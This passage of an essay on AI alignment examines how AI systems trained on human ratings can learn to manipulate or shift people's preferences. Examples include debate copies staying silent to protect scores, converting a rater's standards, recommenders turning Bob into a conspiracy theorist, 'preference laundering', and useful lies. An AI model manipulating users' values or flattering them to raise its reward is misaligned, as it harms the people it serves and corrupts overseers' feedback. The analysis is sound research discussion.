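Training an AI requires another version, because the AI has to work to produce the information. One copy of the AI makes a claim, another may add to the claim or rebut it, and so on until no copy expects to gain by continuing. The rater scores each contribution only after the exchange ends, using everything she has heard. If a later copy exposes a claim as misleading, the copy that made the claim gets a lower score.

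Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a case in which this fails. Option A at first seems to be worth 1 and option B 0. A first fact reverses these values, a second refutes the first, and a third refutes the second, so B really is better. Supplying either of the first two facts takes almost nothing off a copy's score, but supplying the third takes off 100. No copy will supply the third, because correcting the rater's choice gains only 1. The second fact would therefore go unanswered, and the copy that had supplied the first would score −1. That copy does better by saying nothing, so the rater wrongly sticks with A. They hope to show that the harm can't exceed what a copy would lose by defending the right information, but haven't yet done so. For music that loss may be large, because anyone can call quartets dull in a few words, while a full rebuttal might take ten years of lessons.

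The mechanism also doesn't distinguish a better-informed judgement from a changed standard. The model holds the rater's utility function fixed, so information can change only her beliefs about the options, but a real rater's standards may change too. Suppose a message gives her a sudden love of quartets without giving her any reason that she would have recognised. By her original standards, *s*, an evening of quartets is worth 1 and an evening at home 3. By her new standards, *t*, the quartets are worth 9 and the evening at home still 3. She now chooses the quartets and scores the message at 9 − 3 = 6, although by *s* it made her choice worse by 2. An AI trained on her final scores would learn to send more such messages, and it could get the same score by making her love something worthless just as much.

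Another copy might warn her that the message had manipulated her, but this would help only if she still cared. The designers could instead have a separate AI agent score the messages by *s*. That would remove the incentive to convert her, but also any reward for freeing a bigot from his hatred. The agent would also need an accurate copy of *s*, which brings back the first problem.

### Systems that change what they learn from

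An AI can change people's preferences even if no one designed it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the AI's actions. The same event can then be good by her earlier standards and bad by her later ones, so the designers have to choose which standards count.

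In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100, so three exposures total 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them will therefore convert him, and Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that maximise long-run engagement have a similar incentive. A system that uses Bob's initial preferences won't show him the theories. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his preferences, it will act to keep him one.

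Serving someone's initial preferences may also mean changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preference will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

They compare eight rules, including these two. Applying three of them to the listener shows how much the result depends on the choice of rule. The ratings are the ones she gave earlier to whole lives, with the refrigerator drug rated −20 by *s* and 10 by the standards the drug would give her.

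| Rule | Stay | Train | Take the drug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every life by her initial standards | 8 | 5 | −20 | Stay |
| Judge each life by the standards she ends up with | 8 | 9 | 10 | Take the drug |
| Exclude any life that some standards rate below doing nothing | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Stay |

The second rule resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. The third is the main part of Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It needs no common scale, because it compares lives only within each set of standards. But it excludes the music for the same reason it excludes the drug, and in Bob's case it allows the AI to do nothing at all.

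Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows everyone's reward functions and how they would change, so these difficulties don't come from ignorance. They also point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the AI's influence on Bob seem welcome. Someone who wants to allow the music and forbid the drug must therefore judge the two changes on grounds that the mathematics doesn't include. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Carroll and colleagues classify as a rule that privileges one reward function, also requires such a judgement. A system that plans less far ahead would have no time for slow manipulation, but it might choose clickbait because the loss of trust comes later, so shortening its planning isn't a reliable solution either.

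*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) tries to limit an AI's influence on preferences without forbidding it. It distinguishes momentary wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values, and would limit how much conflict an AI may create between these layers. It would also limit how much the person may regret the whole course of events, judging by the preferences she ends up with. The refrigerator drug could pass both tests if it made her love the hum wholeheartedly. A third limit, on how far an AI may shift someone's preferences, would probably exclude the drug. But a limit on distance alone would restrict the change produced by ten years of music lessons as much as an equally large change for the worse.

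An AI's influence on its users can also contaminate the preference data it learns from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a platform that repeatedly retrains an AI on the outputs its users choose. The users' tastes meanwhile drift towards what the AI shows them, so their later choices partly reflect its earlier output. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system gradually turning its own objectives into its users' wishes.

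The evidence from existing systems is more modest. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model, a system that scores an assistant's possible answers during training. The model sometimes favoured answers that could disempower users when better ones were available, but it had no strong tendency to do so, and the prompts were artificial. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected on a policy with an AI's guidance changed their opinions more than other participants did before a group discussion. By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 on the study's scale). The researchers acknowledge that the early movement could have come from genuine reflection or from steering by the AI.

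### Whether language models can predict a considered judgement

An AI could avoid steering the listener if it could predict her considered judgement without taking her through the reflection. Language models can already predict many of the answers people give now. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes simulated agents, each built from an interview with one participant. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that agents for 1,052 people matched their answers to a general social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people did when they answered again two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 per cent of her answers, an agent with that score would match about 68 per cent.

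*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives slightly different figures for the same line of work: 83 per cent with interviews alone, 86 per cent with survey answers added, and 74 per cent when the agents had only demographic facts. The agents did worse at predicting what people would do in economic games, scoring 66 per cent.

Another dataset covers more than 2,000 people, with 500 answers per person for a model to learn from and 88 for it to predict. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested a small language model on this dataset. A better way of representing the earlier answers raised the share of predictions that exactly matched people's answers from 57.3 to 62.3 per cent in one wave of the survey and from 55.8 to 62.6 per cent in another. These are raw scores, so they aren't comparable with the figures that allow for people's own inconsistency.

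All these results concern what people say now or within a couple of weeks. The two-week comparison even counts a real change of mind as unreliability. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing judgement after reflection. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who chose a side, the share in favour of resuming was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 per cent after they studied the arguments, and 59.2 per cent after three days of deliberation.

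The researchers used each of six language models to simulate 498 respondents. Initial support ranged from 29 to 89 per cent across the models. Reading the arguments reduced support in five models, whereas it had slightly increased support in the panel. After discussion, all six models had a majority for stopping. The agents ended up with similar views when they couldn't see one another's contributions. When the researchers presented an opposing argument as something the agent had said earlier, 81 to 93 per cent of agents switched sides. The agents' changes of mind seem to depend heavily on cues in the prompt.

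The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. Each agent had only five facts about its respondent (age, sex, province, occupation and party), and its discussion was much thinner than the real one. Jang and colleagues could only compare groups, because the organisers hadn't released individual answers from the later stages. And someone who changes her mind about a reactor may have learned about electricity without changing what she values.

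None of these studies tests whether a model can predict an individual's judgement after reflection or a change of values. To test this, researchers could interview people before they begin musical training or become parents, record the model's predictions, and question the same people years later. The listener could learn a great deal about *t* from an accurate model, but not how much weight to give it.

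### Choosing a target

Designers still have to decide what an assistant should aim at. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

A learner could aim at what people ask for. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The new version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and normally treats instructions as the best guide to what people value, within the company's limits. This is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann think a learner needs, and it is sensible because people usually ask for what they want and can complain if they don't get it. But Alice has given two conflicting instructions, and she gave the first to bind her later self,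 which counts against the obvious policy of following the latest.

A personalised assistant might instead try to satisfy the preferences it infers she has now. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises both this approach and fixed targets. If the assistant detects only tonight's craving, she gets the burger. If it also detects a lasting concern for her health, it has to decide which matters more, and her behaviour may fit either answer.

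The third possibility is what Alice would want if she were better informed. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone to smoke if he smokes only because he thinks it harmless. An assistant could avoid most of the difficulty by telling Alice or the smoker the facts. They could then decide for themselves, and might correct the assistant's view of what they want. That isn't possible when they would need years of training to appreciate the information.

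Kazeev and Phan would have AI follow people's aspirations. They argue that people often reward flattery in the moment but prefer accuracy when they reflect on what they want from an AI. They also warn that an AI judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating a runner's chances to get her to train for a marathon. They require honesty, so Alice's assistant couldn't falsely reassure her about her health to make her more satisfied. But they leave contested goals to the user, so honesty doesn't settle which of Alice's requests should prevail.

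Alice's first request looks like the kind of consent Laukkonen and colleagues have in mind. Her second may withdraw it, or it may be what she wanted help resisting. The assistant could ask her at the outset how to treat a change of mind, for example whether to wait a day before acting on it. That seems sensible for fast food, because she will probably still recognise the reason for the delay the next day. It would work less well for the listener, who might have stopped caring about her quiet evenings by the time anyone asked whether she wanted them back.
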